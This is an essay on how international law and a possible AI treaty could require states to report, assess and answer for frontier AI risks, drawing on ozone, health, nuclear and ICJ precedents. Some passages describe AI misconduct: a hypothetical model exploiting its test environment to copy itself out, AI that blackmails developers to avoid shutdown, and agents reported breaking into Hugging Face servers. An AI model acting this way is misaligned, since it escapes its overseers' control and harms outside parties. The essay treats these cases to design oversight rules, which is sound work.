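The ozone treaties deal with slow damage rather than sudden accidents. In 1974, two chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. States adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985, two months before British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. The convention required parties to cooperate on research, exchange information and take appropriate measures, but set no limits on CFCs.

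The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 set the limits, committing industrialised parties to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists were still in Antarctica that month collecting the evidence that would tie the ozone hole to chlorine from CFCs, so governments acted before anyone had established the cause of the hole. But they could already rely on a chemical mechanism that laboratories could test and a loss of ozone that instruments could measure. For the gravest AI risks, scientists have no equally well-tested mechanism and no agreed quantity to measure.

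Three of the Montreal Protocol's features would be useful in an AI treaty. The first is routine reporting, which Article 7 requires whether or not anything has gone wrong. Each party must report its production, imports and exports of the controlled chemicals within nine months of the end of each year. An AI equivalent would be an annual report of large training runs and the computing power they used.

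Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires panels of experts to assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. The parties can then tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. If they cannot reach consensus, they can do so by a two-thirds vote, which binds even those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each state must ratify. An AI treaty could divide its decisions in the same way, so that a vote could lower a computing threshold as algorithms improved, while a new kind of power would still need each party's consent.

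The third feature is the limit on trade. Article 4 bars parties from trading controlled chemicals with non-parties and restricts imports of some products that contain them. This kept manufacturers from escaping the limits by moving to a country outside the protocol, and gave importing countries a reason to join. But a non-party can keep trading if it has submitted its data and the parties find that it complies with the controls. A similar exception to the chip restrictions in the draft by Scher and colleagues would let state C keep buying chips without joining the treaty, provided it followed the rules and reported.

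Trade limits were only part of the reason every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. Substitutes for CFCs were becoming available, developing countries had an extra ten years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid for them to switch. Governments that gave up a frontier AI model would have no equivalent substitute.

Scientists can also check the data that parties report by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018, they revealed that emissions of the gas CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although parties had reported almost no production since 2010. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities acted against illegal producers. An AI incident inside a company's network may leave no trace outside it, so notice would depend much more on the developer's honesty and on whistleblowers.

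### AI incidents and near misses

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to state officials within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. The law gives foreign governments no right to those reports. The Paris Declaration, published by the Government of the Netherlands, refers to serious incidents and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". Those signals would include many near misses, but sharing them is voluntary.

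| Text | What triggers a notice | Deadline | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Notification Convention | Release that may affect another state's safety | "Forthwith" | Neighbours' radiation monitors |
| International Health Regulations | Listed disease, or any two of four criteria | 24 hours after assessment | WHO's use of unofficial reports |
| Montreal Protocol | Nothing; reports are annual | Nine months after the year's end | Measurements of the atmosphere |
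| Paris Declaration | Serious incidents and precursor signals, if states choose to share them | None | None |

Suppose the model in state A exploits a flaw in its test environment and tries to copy itself to an outside server. A network filter, the last safeguard, blocks the transfer, and nobody outside the company is affected.

A trigger like the nuclear convention's would probably not cover this event. While the attempt was under way, A might have had to treat an escape as likely, but afterwards there was no release and no prospect of one. Nuclear regulators share near misses through a seven-level scale of events, but that system is voluntary. The test in the health regulations would work better. Under the health regulations, a state must notify if the answer to any two of four questions is yes, and this event was unusual and had a serious potential impact. The regulations also define an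 event to include "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease", so an event can count before anyone falls ill.

Civil aviation is a more direct model. International rules require states to notify each other of "serious incidents", in which an accident was highly probable but did not happen. The investigations that follow aim to prevent accidents rather than assign blame.

A trigger for AI could combine these approaches:

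> A party shall notify the secretariat when a frontier model under its jurisdiction defeats a safeguard, or when a person steals or misuses such a model, if the event caused serious harm in another state or could reasonably have done so had one more safeguard failed. It shall give notice within 24 hours of assessing the event, and no later than 72 hours after the developer discovers it. The duty applies even if no harm occurred and no effect crossed a border.

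The blocked transfer would be reportable if the model was capable enough to cause serious harm once outside, unless two more independent safeguards stood behind the filter. This exception should keep routine failures from overwhelming the secretariat. The final time limit avoids a problem in the health regulations, under which a slow assessment delays the notice.

This wording would not by itself cover the leaked test report. If the model has never left the laboratory and no safeguard has failed, a finding that it could help someone make a pathogen is a test result, and B would need a separate right to see it. The duty would apply if the model were already on sale and a user had got past its safeguards to obtain that help.

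Developers would argue over what counts as a safeguard and whether another one would have worked. A treaty could reduce such disputes by requiring developers to list their safeguards before training begins. It would also need the health regulations' rule on unofficial reports, since A makes the first judgement about its own developer. So that states lose less by reporting promptly, the parties could agree not to treat a notice as evidence of a breach. They would be unlikely to promise never to restrict the model, because B would want to keep it out of its market if the flaw remained.

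## Duties to prevent harm that bind states without an AI treaty

States accepted duties to report reactor accidents, disease outbreaks and ozone-depleting chemicals by joining treaties. General international law may already impose similar duties on every state, most likely through customary law on cross-border harm and the human right to life. If it does, the disclosure powers in an AI treaty would be easier to justify, because they would mostly add deadlines and procedures to duties states already have.

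### The no-harm rule

Customary international law forbids a state to let its territory become a source of serious harm to other states. The rule goes back to a dispute over a smelter at Trail, in Canada, whose sulphur dioxide drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. A private company ran the smelter, but Canada agreed to arbitration. The *Trail Smelter* arbitrators held in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. They also required the smelter to measure and limit its emissions.

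Two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. The Court reasoned that no state may knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states.

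*Pulp Mills* (2010) concerned a mill that Uruguay had authorised on the river it shares with Argentina. The Court held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to keep activities on its territory from significantly damaging another state's environment. Under this duty of due diligence, a court judges whether the state took the measures reasonably expected of it, not whether it prevented the harm. The state must also enforce its rules with some vigilance, including against private operators. A government that passed a strict AI statute but never checked whether developers obeyed it would probably breach this duty.

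Argentina could not prove that the mill had polluted the river unlawfully, but Uruguay had still breached its duty to inform the two countries' river commission before authorising the work. A state can therefore breach a duty to inform even if no harm follows. However, Uruguay's duty came from a treaty between the two countries, and the mill kept running despite the breach.

### The climate opinion of 2025

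In July 2025, the International Court of Justice applied the duty of prevention to greenhouse gases in an advisory opinion. Such opinions do not bind states, but they are strong evidence of what the law is. This was only the Court's fifth unanimous advisory opinion, according to the American Society of International Law.

The Court held that the duty also protects the global environment, rejecting some governments' argument that it covers only direct harm across a border, like the fumes from Trail. It also held that the duty can apply when harm comes from many public and private sources and nobody can identify each state's share. By the same reasoning, a government could not escape responsibility for supervising its AI developers merely because developers elsewhere were adding to the same danger.

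According to the Court, due diligence includes taking appropriate measures that account for science and international standards, and precautionary measures if necessary. States must also assess risks and, as appropriate, notify and consult each other. The standard depends heavily on a state's capabilities and becomes more demanding as the probability and seriousness of the possible harm increase. For climate change, the Court called it "stringent".

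The International Court of Justice's reasons for requiring a "stringent" standard of care on climate change do not fit AI well. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the science for governments, had established the risk beyond dispute, and every state both contributes to climate change and suffers from it. Scientists have reached no such agreement about extinction from AI, and only a few states host frontier developers. Advocates of AI regulation would have a better argument if they started from the Court's general rule that states must take more care when harm is more serious or more likely. If tests showed that a particular model could help someone start a pandemic, that rule could support a high standard for that model without any analogy to the climate.

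In the closing remarks of its opinion, the Court also called climate change "an existential problem of planetary proportions" (quoted in A&O Shearman's *The ICJ and the climate crisis*). The opinion bases the legal duties on treaties, custom and evidence of significant harm, so it gives little support to the idea that calling a risk "existential" in itself creates powers.

### Whether the rule covers software

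These precedents don't fit AI well. The duty in *Pulp Mills* and the climate opinion applies even when there is only a risk of harm, but it protects only the environment. The rule in *Corfu Channel* covers other kinds of harm, but only if the state knows what is happening.

An engineered pathogen is closest to the environmental cases because it is physical and spreads through living things, and the Court has described the environment as including "the very health of human beings". A model that empties foreign bank accounts has no comparable connection to the environment, so the victims' government would have to rely on *Corfu Channel*.

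Governments have already argued over whether a state's duty not to knowingly let its territory be used to harm other states applies to cyberattacks. In 2015, a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow wrongful cyber operations from their territory, but listed this as a voluntary norm. France and the Netherlands have since treated it as a legal duty, while Israel has doubted that it is one. A dispute about harmful AI software would probably divide states similarly.

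In the hypothetical case, state B can help meet the knowledge requirement by giving state A the leaked test report. A could then no longer plausibly claim that it had no warning. It might still argue that the report was wrong, but it would presumably have to investigate first.

### Duties to assess, notify and consult

The International Law Commission's articles of 2001 turn the general duty of prevention into a procedure. Their preamble, in *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), notes that a state's freedom to permit activities on its territory "is not unlimited". If the articles covered the developer in state A, the procedure would run as follows:

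1. Before authorising the work, A assesses whether it could cause significant harm in other states (Articles 6 and 7).
2. If the assessment shows such a risk, A notifies the states likely to suffer the harm and sends them the assessment and the technical information behind it. It then waits up to six months for their response before deciding (Article 8).
3. Any of the states concerned may request consultations on preventive measures. If they cannot agree, A may still authorise the work, but it must take the others' interests into account (Article 9).
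4. While the work continues, the states exchange information that could help to prevent harm (Article 12).
5. In an emergency, A notifies the states at risk without delay and by the fastest means it has (Article 17).

B can start the process itself under Article 11, which allows a state with reasonable grounds to suspect a risk to request notification, with a documented explanation of its grounds. The leaked report could serve as that explanation. If A thinks it has no duty to notify, it must give documented reasons, and B can then insist on consultations. If B asks during the consultations, A must arrange feasible measures to reduce the risk and, "where appropriate", a suspension of the activity for a reasonable period. That suspension is the closest the articles come to providing for a halt.

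Article 14 allows A to withhold information that is vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, or that concerns intellectual property. A must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much information as it can in the circumstances. For a factory, A might disclose the emissions but not the production method. Deciding what to withhold is much harder for a frontier model, because a test result that reveals a danger may also reveal a military capability and the developer's progress. A could perhaps disclose that the model gives useful help with pathogens and describe the safeguards, while withholding the testers' questions and the model's answers. If A disclosed nothing, its claim of good faith would be hard to believe.

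Since the articles are not a treaty, B could rely only on the parts that have become custom, as the main steps seem to have. In *Pulp Mills*, the Court held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment when an industrial activity may cause significant harm across a border. In 2015, in two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the Court added that a state must notify and consult its neighbour if the assessment confirms the risk and consultation is necessary to decide how to prevent or reduce it. The climate opinion lists assessment, notification and consultation as elements of due diligence. No comparable authority supports the six-month wait as custom.

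The host state also has considerable control over the process, because *Pulp Mills* let each state decide what its assessment must contain, and the duty to notify depends on the result. If the host state chose weak tests and found no danger, it could honestly claim that it had nothing to report. An AI treaty could correct this by setting common tests, which would add more to existing law than a duty to notify alone.

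### The right to life

Human rights law bases the duty to prevent harm on the rights of potential victims. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives every human being a right to life, which the law must protect. The Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts that monitors the Covenant, interprets this right in its General Comment 36. The comment does not bind states, but courts often give such interpretations considerable weight.

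General Comment 36 requires states to exercise due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, and a state can violate the right to life even if nobody dies. The duty extends to threats from private people and companies whose conduct is not attributable to the state, and may require "continuous supervision". States must take reasonable measures, but need not take ones that would burden them disproportionately.

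The Committee's examples of threats to life include industrial accidents, disease and environmental damage. General-purpose AI is not among them, but the list is not exhaustive. The Committee also thinks states should not develop autonomous weapons and put them into operation unless they have established that using them would conform with the right to life. This test is strict, but it concerns machines designed to kill, and the Committee has not applied it to commercial AI models.

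### The argument of Druzin, Boute and Ramsden

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, combine the right to life with environmental law to argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI. Their argument has four steps:

1. Advanced AI may cause human extinction, although nobody knows how likely this is.
2. Precaution is a general principle of international law, so scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay.
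3. The right to life obliges states to act against grave threats, including uncertain ones.
4. States must therefore regulate the development of AI.

Druzin and colleagues begin by distinguishing two problems. People may lose control of a system more intelligent than they are, and the system may pursue goals that conflict with human interests. The catastrophe they fear requires both, since people could correct a badly behaved system that they still controlled, and a well-behaved system might do no harm even if they did not control it. They concede that most experts who warn about AI do not claim that extinction is probable. The premise that catastrophe is possible is modest and hard to refute, but it may be too weak for the legal test that follows.

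That test is foreseeability. Druzin and colleagues sort risks by whether scientists agree that a danger exists, accept that it is possible but don't know its likelihood, or disagree about whether it exists at all. They place extinction from AI in the third group. It is difficult to see how a government could reasonably be required to foresee a threat when informed scientists still dispute that it exists.

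Druzin and colleagues answer that courts have moved beyond immediate dangers. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the police knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to a particular person's life. The test was less strict in later cases on dangerous activities, which concerned hazards such as a rubbish tip and a reservoir close to people's homes. But those hazards were well understood. A methane explosion at the tip, outside Istanbul, led to the deaths of 39 people in 1993, two years after experts had warned the authorities of that danger. The officials did not know when an explosion would happen, but it was well established that methane could cause one.

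Druzin and colleagues also rely on *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), which concerned a more distant threat. Torres Strait islanders complained that rising seas would make their islands uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. The Human Rights Committee was willing to consider a threat that distant, but it found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. A government accused of neglecting superintelligence could make the same argument, and the scientific evidence for the islanders' claim was far stronger. Druzin and colleagues would object that people may be unable to regain control of AI once they lose it. This is a good reason to act early if the danger is real, but it does not help show that the danger is foreseeable.

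The argument is much stronger for a catastrophe smaller than extinction. In the hypothetical case, A may hold a test result about a specific model and a recognised kind of harm. If the result is sound, an outbreak is reasonably foreseeable in a way that extinction is not, and General Comment 36 would require A to supervise the developer. The right to life therefore supports regulation best when the danger is closest to California's definition of catastrophe, although Druzin and colleagues based their case on extinction.

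The legal status of precaution is disputed, and the climate opinion treats it as a guide to interpreting other rules. The argument therefore relies mainly on the right to life, where General Comment 36 endorses precaution only for environmental damage, climate change and unsustainable development. Druzin and colleagues extend it to AI, arguing that courts should interpret rights in ways that make them effective. They quote Yuval Shany, the comment's lead author, who warned that states cannot wait until "the very last minute" and must deal with the causes of a violation. The extension is reasonable, but no court or UN committee they cite has made it. Even without it, the duty to protect life covers threats unrelated to the environment.

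Duties to people abroad are more contested. General Comment 36 applies the right to life to activities at home that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on people in other countries. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a similar view of cross-border environmental damage in 2017. But in 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear claims that young people in Portugal brought against 32 other states over their emissions. The United States maintains that the Covenant protects only people who are both within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction. China has signed the Covenant but has not ratified it.

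Druzin and colleagues reply that the right to life is also customary law, so it binds states that have not joined the Covenant. This is persuasive for the ban on arbitrary killing, but it is less clear that custom requires a state to supervise companies to protect people in other countries. That question matters much less for extinction risks, because they also threaten A's own population, and A would have to address them even if it owed nothing to people in B.

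Even if all the premises hold and states must regulate AI, they would have a wide choice of means. The European Court has allowed governments such a choice while requiring them to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. Druzin and colleagues do not say which form AI regulation should take. They criticise existing laws for neglecting extinction, and discuss a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. California has since enacted SB 53, which covers models that evade control, and a government with a similar law could plausibly claim to have met its duty.

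A government could also point out that AI may save lives. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, encouraged states in a 2021 recommendation to use AI to protect health and contain outbreaks. If a halt delayed a treatment, the right to life would support arguments both for and against the halt.

### Regulating, informing and inspecting

Existing law supports a state's duty to regulate at home, its duty to inform other states, and those states' right to inspect to very different degrees. An advocate can move from one claim to the next without justifying each step.

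| Claim | Best support | Main weakness | What state B could obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A must regulate its developers | Right to life; due diligence | A chooses the means | A legal argument that A must supervise the developer |
| A must inform other states | The Court's cases on notification; the Commission's articles | A assesses the risk and may keep secrets | A reasoned reply, and perhaps a summary of the tests |
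| Other states may inspect | No general rule | A has to consent | Nothing that A does not offer |

The duty to regulate is the best established, at least for dangers that a government can reasonably foresee. But other states gain little from it directly, because a government can fulfil it entirely through its own agencies and keep the findings to itself.

A duty to inform has reasonable support when a state knows of a serious danger to another. Albania had to warn ships about mines, and a government that knew a dangerous model had escaped into foreign networks would be in a similar position. For uncertain risks, the closest case concerns a plant at Sellafield, in England, that was to make reactor fuel from plutonium. In 2001, Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop the plant from opening. The tribunal refused, but it ordered Ireland and the United Kingdom to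 exchange information about the risks because "prudence and caution" required cooperation. Ireland also sought passages that the United Kingdom had removed from reports on the plant as commercially confidential. In 2003, arbitrators held that the marine pollution treaty Ireland relied on did not cover that kind of information.

A treaty that required A to share safety findings would therefore build on existing law, though much of that law is untested for AI. The treaty would add a fixed deadline, common tests and a narrower exception for secrets. A government could still object to those details, but it would have difficulty arguing that other countries have no legitimate interest in the danger its developers pose to them.

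The duty to prevent harm does not give other states a right to inspect. Three weeks after the explosions in the Corfu Channel, the Royal Navy swept Albanian waters for mines without permission, and Britain argued that it had been entitled to secure the evidence. The International Court of Justice held unanimously that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty, even though Britain had lost sailors and a destroyer and its suspicions about the mines were correct.

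States that wanted inspectors have written a right of entry into a treaty. The UN's 1997 convention on shared rivers provides for fact-finding commissions in some disputes and obliges parties to let them enter and inspect relevant facilities. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm also provide for fact-finding commissions, but contain no similar right of entry. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice found a customary duty to cooperate but left states free to choose the means, provided they act in good faith and with due diligence, so a state could choose to send documents instead of admitting inspectors.

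The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, has asked for more than existing law provides. Opening a session of the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026, he said he shared the concern of people in the industry that advanced AI could pose "an existential risk to humanity" (Türk, 2026, *HRC63*). He cited AI that escapes its test environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off. According to Katanich, he seemed to be referring partly to the OpenAI agents that in July broke into servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software (*UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*).

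Türk wanted countries that host AI or belong to its supply chains to agree on red lines, and he called for independent verification. He presented both as things the world needs, but did not claim that the right to life already obliges states to admit verifiers. He also promised to write to AI companies, urging them to reduce the risks within their control. He could only urge them because, as Druzin and colleagues concede, human rights law does not yet impose direct legal obligations on companies.

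## Standing: who may demand information, an inspection or a remedy

State A may have duties under existing law or an AI treaty, but what state B can do if A neglects them depends on standing. Standing is the legal entitlement to make a demand, start a procedure or bring a claim. The word covers three different entitlements, and a state can have one without the others:

- triggering a treaty procedure, such as a request for clarification or a challenge inspection, which usually requires only that the state is a party and that the facts meet the treaty's test;
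- invoking another state's responsibility, which means formally claiming that it has broken an obligation and must stop or make amends;
- bringing a case before an international court, which also requires the other state to have accepted the court's jurisdiction.

A government needs none of these to complain. The International Law Commission (2007) explains in its commentary on state responsibility that a state may criticise a breach, protest or remind another state of its obligations without showing any particular interest in the matter. B can therefore ask A about the leaked test report at any time. Standing matters if A ignores the question.

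### Injured states and other states

The main rules on invoking a state's responsibility are in the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which are separate from the Commission's articles on preventing cross-border harm from the same year. Neither set is a treaty, but courts rely on many of the responsibility articles as statements of customary international law.

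Article 42 treats a state as injured in three situations. The simplest is the breach of an obligation owed to it individually, such as a host country's duty to protect its embassy. A state is also injured if another state breaches an obligation owed to a whole group and the breach specially affects it, as when a country pollutes the high seas and damages a coastal state's beaches. Finally, a breach injures every other state in the group if it radically changes their position with respect to further performance of the obligation. Arms control is the usual example, because each party disarms on the understanding that the others will too.

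A treaty that halted the training of advanced AI, like the draft by Scher and colleagues, would probably work like an arms control treaty in this respect. If one party secretly trained a superintelligence, the others would have little reason to keep holding back, so all of them could claim as injured states. B could claim even if it had no AI industry and so nothing to hold back, because the test in Article 42 depends on the character of the breach, not on how much each state gave up. A duty to share test results seems different. If A shared its results late, the other parties could keep sharing theirs, so B would be an injured state only if the delay specially affected it.

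Article 48 lets a state that is not injured invoke another state's responsibility for breaching either of two kinds of obligation. The first is an obligation *erga omnes partes*, which is owed to a group of states that includes the invoking state and protects the group's collective interest. In a treaty, this means an obligation owed to all the parties. The second is an obligation *erga omnes*, which is owed to the international community as a whole. The non-injured state can demand that the other state stop the breach, give assurances against repetition and compensate the victims, but it cannot claim compensation for itself.

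This limit would matter little to B in a dispute over disclosure, because B wants the test results and demanding that A stop withholding them means demanding an end to the breach. The difference between injured and non-injured states is greater for self-help. An injured state may temporarily suspend some of its own obligations towards the wrongdoer to induce it to comply, but Article 54 leaves open whether a non-injured state may do the same.

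A treaty can replace these rules with its own. In 1921, Germany refused to let the steamship *Wimbledon* through the Kiel Canal, and Britain, France, Italy and Japan sued under a clause of the Treaty of Versailles. As the International Law Commission notes, Japan had no specific interest in the ship's voyage, but the treaty entitled it to sue. A treaty can also narrow standing. If an AI treaty provided that its governing council would respond to breaches, A could argue that B had given up the right to respond alone. The Commission leaves that question to be decided by interpreting each treaty, so drafters who want every party to keep its right should state this in the text.

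### From South West Africa to the climate opinion

The International Court of Justice was slow to accept that a state could sue over harm to others. In 1960, Ethiopia and Liberia sued South Africa, arguing that apartheid in South West Africa, now Namibia, violated the League of Nations mandate under which South Africa governed the territory. Neither claimed to have suffered harm itself. In *South West Africa* (1966), the judges divided equally and the president's casting vote defeated the claims. The Court held that only the League, not its individual members, had a right to hold South Africa to its duties towards the inhabitants, and that international law did not recognise a general right to sue in the public interest.

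The Court took a different view four years later in *Barcelona Traction* (1970), a dispute about a power company in Spain. Belgium sued on behalf of Belgian shareholders and lost because the company was Canadian, so the right to claim belonged to Canada. But the Court remarked that states owe some obligations to the international community as a whole, and that "all States can be held to have a legal interest" in them. Its examples were the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and racial discrimination. Because the remark did not affect the result, it was unclear for decades whether a state could sue on that basis.

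*Belgium v. Senegal* (2012) concerned Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad who was living in Senegal and was accused of mass torture. Belgium wanted Senegal to prosecute or extradite him under the UN convention against torture. The Court held that any party to the convention may invoke another's responsibility for a breach, because all parties have a common interest in bringing torturers to justice. It therefore did not need to decide whether Belgium had been specially affected.

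In 2019, The Gambia accused Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, hundreds of thousands of whom had fled to Bangladesh. Myanmar argued that only a specially affected state, meaning Bangladesh, could complain. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2022), the International Court of Justice rejected this argument by 15 votes to 1 and let the case proceed, because every party to the Genocide Convention has an interest in preventing genocide anywhere.

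Both cases depended on treaties that the two sides had joined and that allowed parties to take disputes to the Court. Both treaties also protect human beings and give states little individual advantage. An AI treaty would serve both kinds of interest. A duty to report a stolen model would protect everyone, but a promise to supply a particular country with chips would look like an obligation to that country alone. Stating in the preamble that the treaty's purpose is to prevent catastrophe would support the claim that its safety duties protect a collective interest.

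The 2025 climate opinion extended the idea to customary law. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, the Court held that states owe duties to the international community as a whole to protect the climate system from greenhouse gases, including the customary duty to prevent significant cross-border harm. PINA, a Pacific news service, concluded that any state may invoke responsibility for a breach, which strengthens the position of small island states against major emitters.

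The Court based this finding on a common interest in shared parts of the environment, such as the atmosphere and the high seas. It did not hold that every duty to prevent cross-border harm is owed to everybody. If a factory's smoke damages only the fields of the country next door, that country is still the one with a claim.

### The argument from shared exposure

An advocate of AI regulation could build on these cases as follows:

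1. A pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI would endanger every population, wherever the developer was.
2. All states therefore have a common interest in preventing it.
3. A state owes duties that protect such an interest to the international community as a whole.
4. Any state may therefore invoke the responsibility of one that fails to supervise its developers.

Many governments would accept the first two steps. The UN technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that countries should cooperate because the risks of AI cross borders and because countries differ greatly in their capacity to assess and manage them. He added that 135 countries mentioned AI at the General Assembly in September 2026, up from about 50 a year earlier. Speeches are weak evidence of law, but these make it harder to claim that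 only countries with AI developers have an interest in AI.

The argument is most persuasive for extinction or a global pandemic, which no country could be confident of escaping. It is weaker for harm that falls on identifiable victims. At the Bridgetown summit, Prime Minister Mottley of Barbados agreed that an AI developer should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, allAfrica reported. Barbados would not need a theory of common interest, because the attack would specially affect it. But an international claim would still require a breach by the developer's home state. Under Article 8 of the International Law Commission's articles, a company's conduct counts as the state's if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Otherwise, Barbados would have to either show that the home state had failed in its duty to supervise the developer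 or pursue the developer in a national court.

The bank example fits a broader complaint, often made about climate change, that small states bear risks they did not help create. Mottley herself complained about having no say in the rules. Guterres made a similar point when he noted that 111 of the countries at a UN dialogue on AI in July had never before taken part in a discussion of AI.

Under Articles 42 and 48, standing depends on whom the wrongdoer owed the obligation to. Having no part in creating a risk makes a state's complaint fairer but does not give the state standing, and a large emitter or an AI power could have standing too. A state's own conduct matters later, when a court sets compensation, because Article 39 requires the court to consider any wilful or negligent contribution by the injured state. A country that merely suffered an attack would lose nothing on this ground, but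 one that had connected an unreliable AI agent to its banks without basic safeguards might recover less. Gill warned that careless use of AI creates risks wherever it happens.

Standing for all is nonetheless more valuable to small states than to large ones, which have other means of pressure. The Gambia, with fewer than three million people, could bring its case on the same terms as any great power that had joined the convention. But it had to overcome three obstacles that shared exposure to a risk does not remove.

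### An obligation must exist

Under Article 13 of the International Law Commission's articles, a state breaches an obligation only if the obligation binds it at the time. Even if A's failure to share the test results frightens every government, nobody can invoke A's responsibility unless some rule required A to share the results. The argument from exposure must therefore establish a duty before it can establish standing, and the best candidates are the duty to prevent cross-border harm and the right to life.

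Druzin and colleagues argue that such a duty already exists for extinction risk, but acknowledge a gap in the academic literature on the question. Other lawyers describe such duties as future reforms. Sayapin, in *International Law for a Fragile World*, criticises a legal order that responds only after breaches occur and argues that states "should be required" to identify and reduce technological risks in advance. He proposes compulsory risk assessments for high-impact AI and would make information-sharing and joint oversight primary obligations. On his account, a government could hardly be in breach of these duties today, because states have not yet accepted them.

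B may also be unable to claim a breach until an AI catastrophe happens. Under Article 14(3), a state breaches an obligation to prevent a given event when the event occurs. The International Court of Justice applied this rule to genocide in 2007. Serbia's duty to act began when it learned of a serious risk, but it was responsible for failing to prevent genocide only because the massacre at Srebrenica took place. If the duty to prevent an AI catastrophe works the same way, a claim over human extinction would arise too late to help anyone.

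B would do better to rely on duties that A can breach before any harm occurs. A state that fails to assess a danger or notify its neighbours is in breach as soon as it misses the required step, as Uruguay was in *Pulp Mills*. A treaty duty to hand over test results within a fixed time would work the same way, so states could bring a claim under the disclosure provisions of an AI treaty long before they could under a general duty to prevent disaster.

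### The other state must have accepted the court's jurisdiction

The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Rwanda at the International Court of Justice in 2002 over killings and other grave abuses during the war in eastern Congo. It relied on several treaties, including the Genocide Convention, which Rwanda had joined with a reservation that excluded the Court's jurisdiction. In *Armed Activities* (2006), the Court held that it could not hear the case, because its jurisdiction depends on consent even though the duty not to commit genocide is owed to the whole world. The Court added that states remain responsible for their unlawful acts whether or not they have accepted its jurisdiction.

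If an accusation of genocide cannot overcome a lack of consent, a risk of catastrophe from AI presumably cannot either. A state can consent through a treaty clause, a special agreement for one case or a general declaration accepting the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. Only about 75 states have made such a declaration, often with exceptions. The United States withdrew its declaration in the 1980s and China has none, so other states could seldom sue the two leading AI powers without their agreement. For AI, the need for consent is probably the greatest of the three obstacles. A treaty could remove it with a clause on disputes, but the two countries would probably insist on omitting that clause or on a right to exclude it, since both excluded the equivalent clause when they joined the Genocide Convention.

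### The two states must have a dispute

Between 1946 and 1958, the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands. In 2014, the Marshall Islands sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, so only those three cases proceeded.

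In *Marshall Islands v. United Kingdom* (2016), the Court dismissed the claim because the two states had no dispute when the case began. A dispute exists only if the defendant was aware, or could not have been unaware, that the other state positively opposed its views. The Marshall Islands relied mainly on statements it had made at international meetings. In one, it said that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to meet their legal obligations, but it did not single out the United Kingdom or identify which British conduct was unlawful. The judges split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote decided the case. James Crawford, who had led the International Law Commission's work on state responsibility, dissented.

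Critics found the decision formalistic, since a state that sues usually disagrees with the defendant. But its practical effect on a well-advised government is modest. The Gambia, for example, sent Myanmar a diplomatic note a month before filing its case, setting out its accusations and demanding compliance. Myanmar did not reply, and the Court treated the silence as evidence that Myanmar rejected the claims.

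General warnings about AI, such as signing the Finnish-Norwegian call or speaking about frontier models at the General Assembly, would not create a dispute with A. B would have to write to A, identify the developer and the test report, name the rule that A had broken and ask for a specific response. The United Kingdom changed its declaration in 2017 to require six months' written notice of any claim, and to exclude cases on nuclear disarmament unless the other recognised nuclear powers also consent. A government worried about AI lawsuits could add a similar exception before anyone sued it.

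### Who should be able to trigger a treaty's procedures

Most of these difficulties disappear if a treaty lets someone start a procedure without alleging a breach. The drafters then have to decide who may start it. Rivals may abuse the procedure to learn secrets or delay each other's work if too many people can start it, but it may never be used if too few can.

| Who can start the procedure | Existing example | Risk of abuse | Risk of deadlock |
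|---|---|---|---|
| Any party | Challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention | High, because one rival is enough | Low, if stopping the request takes a large majority |
| A group of parties | Expert missions under the Moscow Mechanism | Moderate, because allies can act as a bloc | Moderate, because a state with few friends may lack support |
| Technical secretariat | World Health Organization's requests to verify outbreak reports | Low, if staff are independent | Moderate, because staff may avoid offending powerful members |
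| Scientific panel | Alerts under the EU's AI Act | Low, apart from experts' ties to developers | Moderate, because experts may disagree or lack data |
| Whistleblowers | Public complaints under the Aarhus Convention | High without screening | Low, because governments cannot vote on a report |

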